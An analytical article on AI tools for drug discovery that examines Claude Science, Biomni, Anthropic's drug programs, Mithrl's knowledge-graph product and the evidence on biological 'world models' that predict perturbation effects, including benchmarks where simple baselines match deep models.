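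Anthropic released Claude Science in beta on June 30, 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes an app that runs on a scientist's computer or the laboratory's computing cluster. A coordinating agent has more than 60 skills and connectors for fields such as genomics, proteomics and chemistry. A skill is a set of instructions, often with code, that a model loads when needed. The agent drafts a plan, asks before using new computing resources, and can start other agents to do parts of the work. A reviewer agent checks for wrong citations, numbers with no traceable source, and figures that do not match the code behind them.

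Each figure comes with the full message history and the exact code and software environment that produced it. Large or sensitive datasets can stay on the laboratory's machines, and the app sends Claude only the context needed for each step. That context may still include confidential information, as with Mithrl's platform.

Claude Science also weakens Ganesh's argument from specialization. It can call specialized biology models, including Boltz-2, which predicts the structures of molecules and how tightly they bind, and Evo 2, the successor to the Evo model that Ganesh discussed. If a general model can use these models as tools, a drugmaker does not need a separate company to coordinate them.

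In Anthropic's examples, users add their own knowledge. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that travel to a particular organ, used Claude Science to choose targets for its latest experiments. The software ranked candidates by criteria that Manifold had learned from its proprietary data, and Manifold said the software could draw on the context of past programs as it did so. At the Allen Institute, the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq used a general product to build a small evidence layer. Lecoq built about 20 skills for writing long reviews, with agents that read thousands of papers, extract the central claim and main quantitative finding from each, and store them in a database that other agents use to write and check the text.

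Anthropic chose these examples, and neither came with a measured error rate. In a third, somewhat stronger example, Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, said that genetic analyses of brain tumor risk took about a tenth of the usual time, and Francis's group validated the results independently.

Other drugmakers have gone directly to Anthropic. Bristol Myers Squibb said in May it would give more than 30,000 employees access to Claude, Reuters reported. In Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Aviv Regev, the head of research and early development at Genentech, described putting Claude into laboratory workflows so that the company could run cycles of design and experiment with little human intervention. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic counted nine of the world's ten largest drug companies as customers on September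 30, each having paid at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to 刘 (2026) in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The figure does not separate research from other uses, so some of the nine may mostly be paying for help with programming.

### Biomni, an open alternative

A company that wants to build its own system can start from Biomni, a Stanford biomedical research agent whose code is public. Kexin Huang, Jure Leskovec and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *Biomni*, in enough detail to show outsiders how such a system is built.

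To decide which tools a general biology agent needs, the researchers first had an AI agent read recent papers from 25 fields of biomedicine and list the tasks, software and databases that each paper's work required. They then selected from these lists, wrote working versions of the tools and tested them. They ended up with about 150 specialized tools, 59 databases and around 100 software packages. For many databases, Biomni gives the model a description of how the data are arranged, and the model turns a scientist's question into a query, so the developers did not have to write a separate function for every kind of question.

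A model given descriptions of every tool at once may choose badly, so Biomni starts each task by having a language model pick the few that look relevant. The agent then writes a plan and carries it out in code. In the X-12 experiment, it could write one short program that looks up each of the 400 genes, keeps those active in the liver and tests them for shared pathways. The agent reads the output, including any error messages, and revises the plan if something failed.

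On LAB-Bench, a public test of practical biology, Biomni scored about 74% on questions about finding facts in databases and 82% on questions about working with DNA and protein sequences, compared with about 75% and 79% for human experts. On eight more realistic tasks, such as finding the gene responsible for a patient's rare disease, its scores were on average about 43% higher, in relative terms, than those of a coding agent without its biology tools. In the laboratory, a researcher followed Biomni's plan for inserting a short sequence into a ring of DNA, and sequencing confirmed that it had worked.

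The results on the eight tasks support both sides. They show that a model does better with a well-chosen set of biology tools, as Mithrl's investors would expect. But a university group assembled the tools and gave them away, and the models available in 2025 were much weaker than today's. A drugmaker would still have work to do before using Biomni. Its developers warn that it runs model-written code with full access to the computer and should be run in an isolated environment, and some of the databases and programs it uses have licenses that restrict commercial use.

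### Anthropic's own drug programs

Anthropic does more than sell tools. When it launched Claude Science, it said it would look for treatments for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, focusing on the stages before human trials. It expected this experience to help it build better models and tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. By September it had set up a biology laboratory, Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026).

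Anthropic reported its first results on October 27. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organizations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, and Anthropic's own drug programs for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Those programs came from Mithril Medicine, a biotech company that Anthropic had bought in July. Mithril Medicine, a different company from Mithrl, developed medicines and had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger.

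Tranbarger used Claude to manage contracts, logistics and experiments at 11 outside laboratories, and took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice in under 18 months. The treatment, an antibody with two binding ends, reconnects muscle cells to the surrounding tissue. According to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese account of the purchase, mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one on the highest dose. The difference in deaths is weak evidence. If the treated group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable about 14% of the time. Anthropic expects that human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

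Claude mostly coordinated and planned work at Mithril Medicine. That is impressive for so small a company, but it gives little information about whether a general model interprets omics data correctly. Some of the partners' results are closer to Mithrl's business. *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that summarizes the announcement in detail, describes how BigHat Biosciences tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in roughly ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed the measures of success and the experiments. The best variant bound its target more than ten times as tightly as the starting molecule. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, plus 7 they had missed.

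In these projects, a general model worked with unpublished data and without an outside evidence layer. But Anthropic's own scientists took part, and most drugmakers will not get that much help. The projects also did not compare Claude with and without a curated body of evidence, so such a layer might have improved the results.

### What a connector can supply

Mithrl's pitch implies that a general model is not enough because it lacks a company's unpublished data, the standard of proof the company requires, and a record of how a drug program reached its current state. A staff member at XtalPi, a company that combines AI with laboratory work, made a similar objection to Anthropic's plans, telling 刘 that AI laboratories lack high-quality experimental data that is unavailable from public sources. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument.

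A connector can solve much of the problem of unpublished data, since it lets a model read the files when it needs them. Bristol Myers Squibb already uses Claude to analyze proprietary data when planning early clinical trials. But the model has to find the right file. Suppose the abandoned compound from four years ago also raised *HMGCR* RNA. A simple search will find this result if the compound's report mentions the gene, but will probably miss it if it is only one row in a spreadsheet of 20,000 genes. In that case, somebody has to process the old experiments so that software can compare them with X-12.

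Mithrl offers to do this preparation, but an agent might do it too. If the company has 500 old RNA experiments and each takes a minute to compare, an agent could finish in a little over eight hours. It would still have trouble with experiments whose dose nobody recorded or whose "control" could mean two different things, and Mithrl's software would face the same gaps. Mithrl's advantage, if it has one, is that its staff have seen these problems at other companies and already built checks for them.

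Standards of proof are easier to transfer when a company has written them down. For example, a drugmaker might pursue a target only if the effect appears in cells from at least three donors and someone has measured the protein as well as the RNA. It can put this rule in a skill. The Column Group, an investment firm and one of Anthropic's six partners, is setting up a drug company that has already made a Claude skill for judging targets and applied it to 45 target-disease pairs. A model can overlook a written instruction, though, so an important rule should also be in ordinary code that blocks the decision until the protein measurement exists. A company's own engineers can write this check.

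A connector can't retrieve a standard that nobody has written down. An experienced toxicologist may distrust a certain test without ever having explained why, so somebody has to interview the toxicologist and turn the answer into a rule. Mithrl's engineers could do this when they install the platform, but OpenAI also has a life sciences team and works with the consulting firms McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain to fit its model into customers' businesses.

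The history of a program is the hardest of the three to supply through connectors alone. For example, a memo from 2022 might say the company dropped a compound because it damaged liver cells, while another from 2023 traces the damage to an impurity in one batch. A model that retrieves only the first memo would reject the compound, and perhaps X-12 along with it. A knowledge graph can prevent this by storing a link that shows the second memo overturned the first, provided someone or some agent has noticed the connection. A careful agent could also do without a graph by searching for later documents before accepting any old conclusion, though this would be slower.

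OpenAI is moving into this area too. On October 20 it announced that it had bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps drug companies coordinate their programs across departments and outside partners. OpenAI plans to combine it with Rosalind. Software that tracks a program daily can record decisions as people make them, which should be more reliable than reconstructing them years later.

Mithril Medicine was probably an unusually easy case, because one person made the decisions and Claude handled many of the documents. At a large drugmaker, the reasons for a decision may be spread over ten years of slides, emails and meetings, and some of the people who made it will have left. Connectors can reach the surviving written records if the company grants access, but neither they nor Mithrl's graph can recover a reason that nobody recorded.

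## The view that a world model must predict the effects of interventions

With good connectors, a frontier model could find every experiment a drug company has run on compounds like X-12, but many researchers expect a world model to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run.

In September 2026, the Zitnik Lab listed a paper in the journal *Cell* on biomedical world models of this kind. In a perspective from that June, *Towards World Models in Biomedical Research*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) call for a model that infers a biological system's current state from measurements, learns how treatments change that state, and lets researchers simulate an intervention before they pay for the experiment.

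*A World Model of the Virtual Cell*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, sets a stricter standard. It defines the virtual cell as a model that can simulate a cell under any intervention, at every level from single molecules to the cell's shape. It contrasts this with models that perform one task, such as predicting how gene activity changes after a perturbation (a deliberate change, such as adding a drug or switching off a gene). By that standard, most models tested so far are at best parts of a world model.

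In *Virtual Cells*, Noutahi, Hartford and colleagues at the drug company Recursion also want explanations. In their example, a virtual cell should predict that the cancer drug vorinostat turns up genes that suppress tumors, and explain that the drug does this by blocking a family of enzymes called HDACs.

### State, intervention and next state

These definitions share a mathematical core, a learned probability distribution:

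p(next state | current state, intervention, context)

Wang and colleagues write the world model as p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t, c). The state z_t is a list of numbers that summarizes the cells at time t, which the model infers from measurements such as RNA counts. The intervention a_t might be 1 micromolar of X-12, and the context c covers other conditions, such as who donated the cells. The model gives a distribution instead of a single answer because cells in the same dish respond differently and no measurement captures everything about them. A second learned part turns the predicted state into something a laboratory can measure, so researchers can check the prediction.

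A toy model with invented numbers shows how this works. It describes liver cells by only two quantities, their cholesterol and their *HMGCR* RNA, both of which are 1 in untreated cells. Suppose X-12 blocks 60% of the enzyme that *HMGCR* encodes, which leaves 40% working. In each six-hour step, the cells use up half of their cholesterol and make some more. They also adjust their RNA according to how short of cholesterol they were when the step began:

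next cholesterol = 0.5 × cholesterol + 0.5 × RNA × 0.4

next RNA = 1 + 2 × (1 − cholesterol)

| Hours after adding X-12 | Cholesterol | *HMGCR* RNA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 1.60 |
| 18 | 0.60 | 1.90 |
| 24 | 0.68 | 1.81 |

To reach 24 hours, the model uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next step, in what researchers call a rollout. The RNA ends at about 1.8 times its normal level, as in the X-12 experiment, while cholesterol is about a third below normal. The RNA measurement alone could not show whether cholesterol had risen or fallen. The toy model can show this only because its rules assume that X-12 blocks the enzyme. An actual world model has to learn its rules for thousands of genes from data, and an error in the first step carries over into every later one.

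The same model can also predict the effects of other interventions. If the biologists wash X-12 out after 12 hours, the cells still have plenty of *HMGCR* RNA and nothing blocks the enzyme any more. The toy model predicts that cholesterol will overshoot to about 1.5 times its normal level at 24 hours.

A counterfactual question concerns one particular case. Suppose the RNA in one treated dish rose 2.4-fold, and a biologist wants to know what would have happened in that dish without X-12. A model that predicts the average dish well can still be wrong about this one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a three-step method for such questions. The model infers the probable hidden conditions from the observed result (perhaps these cells were already short of cholesterol), changes only the intervention, and predicts the result again with the hidden conditions held fixed.

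A model needs the right data to learn the effects of interventions. In hospital records, people who take statins may have higher cholesterol than people who don't, because doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol. A model that learns only this pattern might predict that statins raise cholesterol. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between simulated treatments may reflect how doctors chose the treatments rather than the treatments' effects. Laboratory experiments largely avoid this problem because researchers decide which cells get the drug.

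A knowledge graph can return the real measurement from the X-12 experiment, which is better evidence about those exact conditions than any prediction. It has no measurement for 6 hours, half the dose or a wash-out unless somebody has done that experiment. Software can link stored relations to propose that X-12 lowers cholesterol, but relations such as "blocks" and "helps to make" don't specify by how much, or when. A predictive world model has to predict this missing information, and it is only useful if its predictions are correct.

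### How developers build these models

Much of the training data comes from a method called Perturb-seq. Researchers silence or activate different genes in a large population of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA separately and identify which gene they altered in it. Sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after the alteration. Developers instead compare groups of altered cells with groups of unaltered ones.

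State, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in June 2025, is a good example. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), it consists of two neural networks. One was trained on 167 million unperturbed cells to summarize a cell's state. The other was trained on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories can keep growing) to predict how a perturbation shifts that state. Given a group of untreated cells and a perturbation, State predicts what a group of treated cells would look like. It predicts only a single step from untreated to treated, so it matches the mathematical core but is much narrower than the simulator that *A World Model of the Virtual Cell* describes.

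GenBio AI, a startup in Palo Alto, is trying to build something closer to the full simulator. Its AIDO Cell, announced in August 2026, covers DNA, RNA, proteins and the whole cell. *GenBio Launches a “Virtual Cell” AI Model*, a Lifespan.io article, describes a plan to train a strong model for each type of data, link the models, and then train the whole network together as one system. *PRAXIS-VirtualCell* (2026), a paper on another virtual-cell system, notes that AIDO Cell maintains the cell's internal state while users apply interventions and take measurements. If a user adds one drug and then another, the second prediction therefore starts from the state the first drug left behind, as in the toy rollout.

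So far AIDO Cell simulates two cell lines, HepG2, from a liver tumor, and K562, from a leukemia patient. In an early demonstration it reproduced the mechanism of the leukemia drug imatinib. This is a reasonable first check but weak evidence of predictive power, because researchers worked out that mechanism long ago and the developers knew what the answer should be. GenBio calls the system a preview. Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* describes the near-term goal as filtering out weak drug ideas early, not replacing animal studies or clinical trials.

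Like Mithrl, the Paris company Bioptimus evidently uses the term "world model" more loosely than researchers do. It applies the term to M-Optimus, which it trained on data from millions of patients, including images of stained tissue, RNA measurements and clinical records (Bioptimus, 2025). The model can predict gene activity from a tissue image, which may make a laboratory test unnecessary. Bioptimus also advertises predictions of how patients will respond to treatment, but the announcement includes no test of whether M-Optimus correctly predicts the effect of an intervention. Such a test would be especially important because the training data come from patients whose doctors chose their treatments.

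### Tests against simple guesses

Training one of these models can take a lot of computing, so it should at least predict better than a simple guess. One such guess is that a perturbation changes nothing, and another is that it has the same effect as the average perturbation.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with guesses of this kind. Their first test used K562 cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The simple method combined the two single effects. If one change doubles a gene's RNA and the other triples it, this method predicts six times as much. All seven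 models had substantially larger errors than the simple method.

Combining the single effects cannot, by definition, predict a surprise, such as two changes that cancel each other out. The researchers therefore tested whether the models could find the surprising combinations, and none did better than a guess of no change. They also tested the models on genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. None consistently beat the average response or a small linear model, which has no deep network. The researchers had asked the models' developers to check the code, so misuse of the models probably doesn't explain the results. However, all the data came from cancer cell lines, and the models might do better on other cells.

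Other groups got similar results. At Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*). In *Systema*, a study of ten datasets, averages did about as well as three established models.

These results were surprising because developers had reported correlations of 0.85 to 0.98 between predicted and measured gene activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, explains that such scores can mislead because silencing a gene typically changes the activity of tens to hundreds of other genes and leaves thousands unchanged. A model that predicts no change from untreated cells will therefore be right about most genes and get an excellent score.

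Gao tested GEARS, a neural network that uses known relations between genes, on 509 perturbations absent from its training data. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured gene activity. When Gao compared only the changes from untreated cells, the correlation fell to 0.076, below the 0.267 achieved by predicting the average change every time. Gao then retrained the network to match the changes directly, which raised the correlation to only 0.179, or 0.218 with further corrections. One of those corrections used the measured effects of similar perturbations. Choosing those perturbations perfectly would have raised the correlation to 0.592, so much of the difficulty seems to be in identifying which perturbations are similar.

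### New cell types and drugs

Drugmakers most need predictions for cells that are hard to experiment on, such as rare cell types or diseased cells that grow poorly outside the body. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cell @ ICLR* warns that a model may do well on a convenient test and then fail on a new cell type or disease, which can be expensive in drug discovery. The warning is more convincing because Valence Labs develops such models itself.

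The Arc Institute runs an annual contest on this problem. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions to the first, in 2025. Arc had silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and gave the teams some of the results as training data. Arc's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledges that the models did not consistently beat a naive baseline. They had become better at telling perturbations apart and at finding which genes changed, but almost all had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline. The winning team, from BioMap Research, found that purely AI-based methods did not reliably beat statistical ones, so it also gave its network simple statistics, including how often each gene had changed in the training data.

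The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of silencing genes in cell lines where they had seen no perturbations. They received only measurements of the untreated cells and a list of genes, though they could train on any other data. A laboratory at Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won with a score of 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). The score combines six metrics and is not the percentage of correct predictions. According to DeepTech's headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers.

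Some of the best published results on new cell lines come from linear models. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, held out each of four cell lines in turn. Their model represents each silenced gene with a short list of numbers, the same in all cell lines, and learns how those numbers relate to changes in RNA in each line. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the measured changes, which means they account for roughly 22% of the variation. An earlier linear method reached a correlation of 0.38, and the new model also did better than State.

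Even this result depended on many experiments in the new cell line, where the model had already been trained on 80% of the perturbations. With only ten experiments, a version for small samples reached 0.355, while averaging the results from the other cell lines gave 0.320. A drugmaker with a new type of cell would gain something, but not much, from running those ten experiments.

Drug researchers often have the opposite problem, as with X-12. They can see how a compound has changed the cells and want to know what it acted on. Sharma and Zelezniak tested this by asking which of 1,157 genes had been silenced. In the same four cell lines, their linear method put the right gene in its top ten 66% of the time, against 54% for ExPert, a deep network. ExPert did much better than the linear method, at 75% against 44%, when the training data included cells from the same donor under another condition.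 Deep networks may therefore be the better choice for cells a company has studied well, and linear methods for unfamiliar cells. GEARS and two other models built to predict the effects of perturbations did little better than chance at identifying the silenced gene.

There is less evidence on drugs than on silenced genes. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model that predicts the effects of both, and notes that none of the models it was compared with could predict the effects of chemicals. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports errors similar to or lower than those of strong competitors in tests that include Tahoe-100M, a large dataset of cells' responses to drugs. State and a linear model remained competitive on some measures. These results are more encouraging than those on silenced genes, but they come from the model's own developers.

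### The developers' replies

One reply, made in *Diversity by Design* (2025), is that common metrics favor models that predict averages. Suppose half of all perturbations raise a gene by 2 units and the other half lower it by 2. A model that always predicts no change has an average squared error of 4. A model that predicts a change of 2 and gets the direction right 70% of the time is off by 4 units the other 30% of the time, so its average squared error is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. The second model scores worse even though it is the only one that could help a biologist choose a target.

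The argument is sound, but it does not fully explain the poor results. Correlation ignores the overall size of the predicted changes, so it does not penalize large ones, yet GEARS still did worse than the average in Gao's test. Metrics that reward larger predicted changes have problems too. In Arc's 2025 contest, teams could improve their score for telling perturbations apart by making all their predicted changes larger, which was one reason Arc switched to six metrics. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that several recent studies have found metrics on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as open.

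Developers also blame a shortage of data. The Arc Institute, which shares data with the company Tahoe and the research organization Biohub, argues that models need large datasets from many kinds of cells, especially cells treated with drugs. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on ordinary cells helped very little but training on perturbed cells improved predictions, and Illumina (2026) attributed its win to its own dataset, the Billion Cell Atlas. But in the test by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model benefited most. More data may therefore improve every model's predictions without making the most complex models the best.

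### Using stored knowledge to make predictions

Written knowledge can also improve predictions, so the two meanings of "world model" are less separate than they seem. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) compared ten trained models on a cell line absent from their training data. The best was a linear model that represents each gene by a language model's encoding of a written description. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the measured changes, compared with 0.460 for the best deep network, which the paper introduced.

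*VCWorld* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model reason over a knowledge graph of drugs, genes, proteins and pathways, built from seven public databases. A user might ask whether a certain statin changes the activity of *HMGCR* in liver tumor cells. The software collects what the graph contains about the drug and the gene, and a language model writes a description of each. The software then retrieves the most similar past experiments, including some in which the gene's activity changed and some in which it did not. Finally, a language model works through this material step by step and answers yes or no. Users can also ask whether the gene's activity goes up or down.

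Wei and colleagues tested VCWorld on 348 drugs and five cell lines from Tahoe-100M, holding back 70% of the drugs. VCWorld predicted the direction of a gene's change correctly 66% to 72% of the time, depending on the cell line, compared with 52% to 61% for a graph-based neural network. It correctly predicted whether a gene changed at all 61% to 71% of the time, but this fell to about 52% without the biological context. The comparison with and without this context is the most relevant to Mithrl, because the language model stayed the same and only the stored knowledge changed.

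The figures for whether a gene changed have problems, though. A standard measure of ranking gives the chance that a method places a gene that changed above one that did not. VCWorld scored 42% to 52%, no better than guessing, while the graph network scored 59% to 69%. The paper's score for a random ranking implies that 58% to 78% of the genes in the test had changed. If so, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about as often as VCWorld. State was right only 9% to 47% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, but the researchers had to convert its numerical output into yes-or-no answers, which probably suited it badly. The result on direction is therefore better evidence for VCWorld than the claim that it far outperforms other models.

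VCWorld also covers only part of the mathematical definition. It predicts whether one gene changes, and in which direction, but does not produce a complete new state from which to predict the next step, so it cannot, for example, run the wash-out experiment. Its advantage is that a biologist can read its reasoning and check the past experiments behind it. Wei and colleagues presented VCWorld in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

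*rbio1* combines the two approaches during training. Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. In biology, checking an answer often takes a slow and expensive experiment, so rbio1's developers scored answers with a biological model's predictions instead. In simplified form, the language model might answer that silencing gene A changes gene B. If the biological model gives this a probability of 80%, the answer receives a reward of 0.8, and the opposite answer would receive 0.2. Over many questions, the language model learns to give answers that the biological model considers likely.

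The system achieved the best results to date on PerturbQA, a set of questions about the effects of perturbations, without new experiments for training. However, the language model could also learn the biological model's mistakes. Judging from Gao's results, using GEARS to check the answers, for example, would reward many wrong ones. The developers also used existing biological knowledge as a source of rewards, so a company with a well-curated knowledge graph could try the same method.

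A system that combines a language model with biological data may make little use of the data. In October 2026 the Zitnik Lab released BioMirage, a set of four tests that show which inputs a biological reasoning model relies on. The lab found that such models often do not use their biological inputs. A developer can roughly gauge how much a system relies on its stored knowledge by removing that knowledge and measuring how much worse the answers become, as Wei and colleagues did.

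### Which meaning fits Mithrl

Mithrl's public descriptions fit the looser, commercial meaning of a store of findings that other AI models use. They do not describe anything that takes the state of a cell and an intervention and returns a distribution over the next state. Its job advertisements come closer, with one including the word "simulation" in the job title and another mentioning link prediction. But link prediction would at most suggest that X-12 affects a certain gene, not how the cells change between 6 and 24 hours or after a wash-out.

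This does not make the product worse. Many predictive models have done poorly, so a drugmaker may reasonably prefer a store of measured results. But the name could mislead a buyer, who might expect to test a drug in simulation and instead get a summary of other scientists' findings.

Mithrl could add prediction by letting its harness call an outside model, as Claude Science does with specialized biology models. The State model's license allows only noncommercial use, so Mithrl would have to choose another model or negotiate terms. It would also have to show that its own knowledge improved the predictions, since otherwise a customer could use the outside model directly.

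To justify calling its product a world model in the research sense, Mithrl would need to predict experimental results in advance. For X-12, its software could predict how much each gene's RNA will change in cells from a new donor after 6, 12 and 24 hours, and after a wash-out at 12 hours, with a probability for each prediction. The laboratory would then run the experiment. One success would prove little, so Mithrl would have to repeat this with dozens of compounds and several types of cells, using unpublished results that neither its knowledge graph nor the frontier models could contain. It should score the predicted changes in RNA, and compare its predictions with those of a linear model and with the average response to similar compounds.

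Mithrl has not published a test like this. It could test its predictions for genes, though not for drugs, by entering Arc's next contest if Arc keeps the 2026 rules, which let teams use any method and any data. A company with a large collection of well-organized experiments might do well, since the top seven teams in 2026 all relied on real experiments.

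## Does a curated knowledge base make the answers more correct?

Mithrl's product could be worth buying even without predicting experiments if it makes a frontier model's answers correct more often. The arguments for a separate evidence layer and for connectors conflict most directly on this point. Mithrl reports that experts rated its system's answers 0.96 for scientific correctness, against 0.60 without its proprietary knowledge system. It also says that the biomedical world model returns 16 times more primary evidence per answer, and that in a separate benchmark the platform used 45% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) than "standard workflows".

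The public account of these figures is DevCuration's report, which attributes all of them to Mithrl. Without the detailed methods, outsiders don't know how many questions Mithrl asked, who wrote them, who rated the answers, or whether the raters could tell which system produced each answer. The correctness score seems to be recent, since Adarsh did not include one in the April account of the company's results.

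DevCuration reports that both sides used the same AI model in the token benchmark, but doesn't report this for the correctness benchmark. "Without its proprietary knowledge system" may well mean the same model with the knowledge switched off, which would be a fair way to measure what the knowledge adds. But if Mithrl's side also had a newer model, or an agent that reviewed each answer, some of the gain came from those.

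### What a score of 0.96 could mean

The simplest reading is that 0.96 and 0.60 are shares of correct answers. Suppose Mithrl asked 50 questions (the number is invented), and its system got 48 right while the comparison system got 30. Another 50 questions of the same kind would give slightly different scores. A confidence interval estimates how far the long-run rate might be from the observed one. The textbook formula works badly near 100%, and here it would put the top of Mithrl's range at 101%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

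(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 0.87 to 0.99 for 48 correct answers and 0.46 to 0.72 for 30. These ranges are far apart, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. Even with 25 questions, the smallest number that could produce both shares, the ranges would come close but not overlap (0.80 to 0.99 and 0.41 to 0.77).

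Sample size is therefore probably not the main weakness. The interval accounts only for chance in drawing questions from a larger pool, not for a pool that favors one side. Developers who write a benchmark while building a product tend to fix the failures they see, so even without cheating, the product gradually becomes better at those questions than at others.

The scores may also be average ratings. If experts rated each answer out of 5, averages of 4.8 and 3.0 would produce scores of 0.96 and 0.60. The comparison system's 50 answers may then all have been partly right, rather than 30 right and 20 wrong. A biologist could work with partly right answers, but a system that is wrong two times in five would mislead them.

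Raters also have to decide whether an omission makes an answer incorrect. An answer about X-12 could contain no false statements and still leave out the one experiment that showed liver damage. A sponsored article on the news site Fierce Pharma describes a test of three frontier models on this kind of problem. As the questions became more complex, all three models gave answers that were still largely accurate but left out more, including past drug programs and supporting evidence. This supports Mithrl's argument that models need more context, although sponsored articles usually favor what the sponsor sells.

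The answer key can be wrong too. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers rechecked six widely used physics benchmarks. They traced most of the audited answers that had been marked wrong to faulty grading, wrong reference solutions or ambiguous questions. After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 61.0% to 87.2% on another. Some of the increase may come from removing flawed questions, because the corrected scores cover only the questions the experts kept. Still, the first increase, 31 points, is nearly as large as the 36-point gap that Mithrl reports. Physics problems with one final answer should also be easier to grade than open questions in biology. If Mithrl's raters used a key based on its own knowledge graph, they may have marked down the comparison system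 for correct answers that were missing from the key.

### More citations and fewer tokens

The figure of 16 times more evidence measures quantity. For X-12, it might mean that a general model cites one paper and Mithrl's system cites 16. Those 16 papers could report independent experiments in human liver cells or reanalyze the same two datasets. The figure also depends on the comparison model, because one that cannot search may cite very little, which makes a 16-fold increase easy to reach.

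A cited paper can also be real but fail to support the claim. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports on a study of OpenScholar, an AI system that draws on 45 million scientific papers. Other language models produced plausible reference lists, but 78% to 98% of the titles did not exist, with the worst rates in biomedicine. When the models cited real papers, the abstracts mostly did not support what they had written. Those models are now obsolete, and current frontier models invent far fewer references.

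Some benchmarks check directly whether the citations support the answer. NF-OSI (2026), an open-science project on the tumor-causing condition neurofibromatosis, tested agents with 130 multiple-choice questions on 14 papers, and scored the answers and the citations separately. For the citations, precision is the share of cited passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of the expected passages that the agent cited. The F1 score combines them:

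F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose four passages bear on a question. An agent that cites two of them and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Another agent cites 16 passages, including all four. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, which gives it a lower F1 of 0.40. A drugmaker might still prefer the second agent for a decision that commits it to years of work, because missing the one contrary study would be far worse than reading 12 irrelevant passages. The first agent would be better for a quick question about which gene to look at next.

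In material for an April webinar, Mithrl (2026) argued that research software should keep a frozen record of every parameter and version, and should always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Both practices help a reviewer find mistakes, but they do not prevent an answer from being wrong.

K-Dense, which sells a competing research agent, compared it with Claude Science on 20 tasks. It found that its agent was better at producing material others could audit, while Claude Science was narrowly ahead on scientific quality. Twenty tasks are too few to establish a narrow lead, but K-Dense had no commercial reason to exaggerate its competitor's strength, which makes Claude Science's lead more believable.

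The token figure is mostly about cost. DevCuration does not explain what the "standard workflows" were. If they put ten whole papers into the model's input for every question, almost any search tool would use fewer tokens by picking out the relevant paragraphs. The cost may also fall by less than 45%, because developers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. For example, if written tokens cost five times as much, and Mithrl cuts the tokens read for a job from 90,000 to 45,000 while the model still writes 10,000, total tokens fall by 45% but the cost falls by only 32%.

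The sums are often small. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved research-level physics problems for an average of less than $3 each. A 45% reduction would save less than $1.35 per problem, far less than the price of one sequencing experiment. The saving would matter more to a company whose agents run thousands of analyses a day, but it would not be worthwhile if the system saved tokens by skipping checks.

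### A bare model or a model that can search

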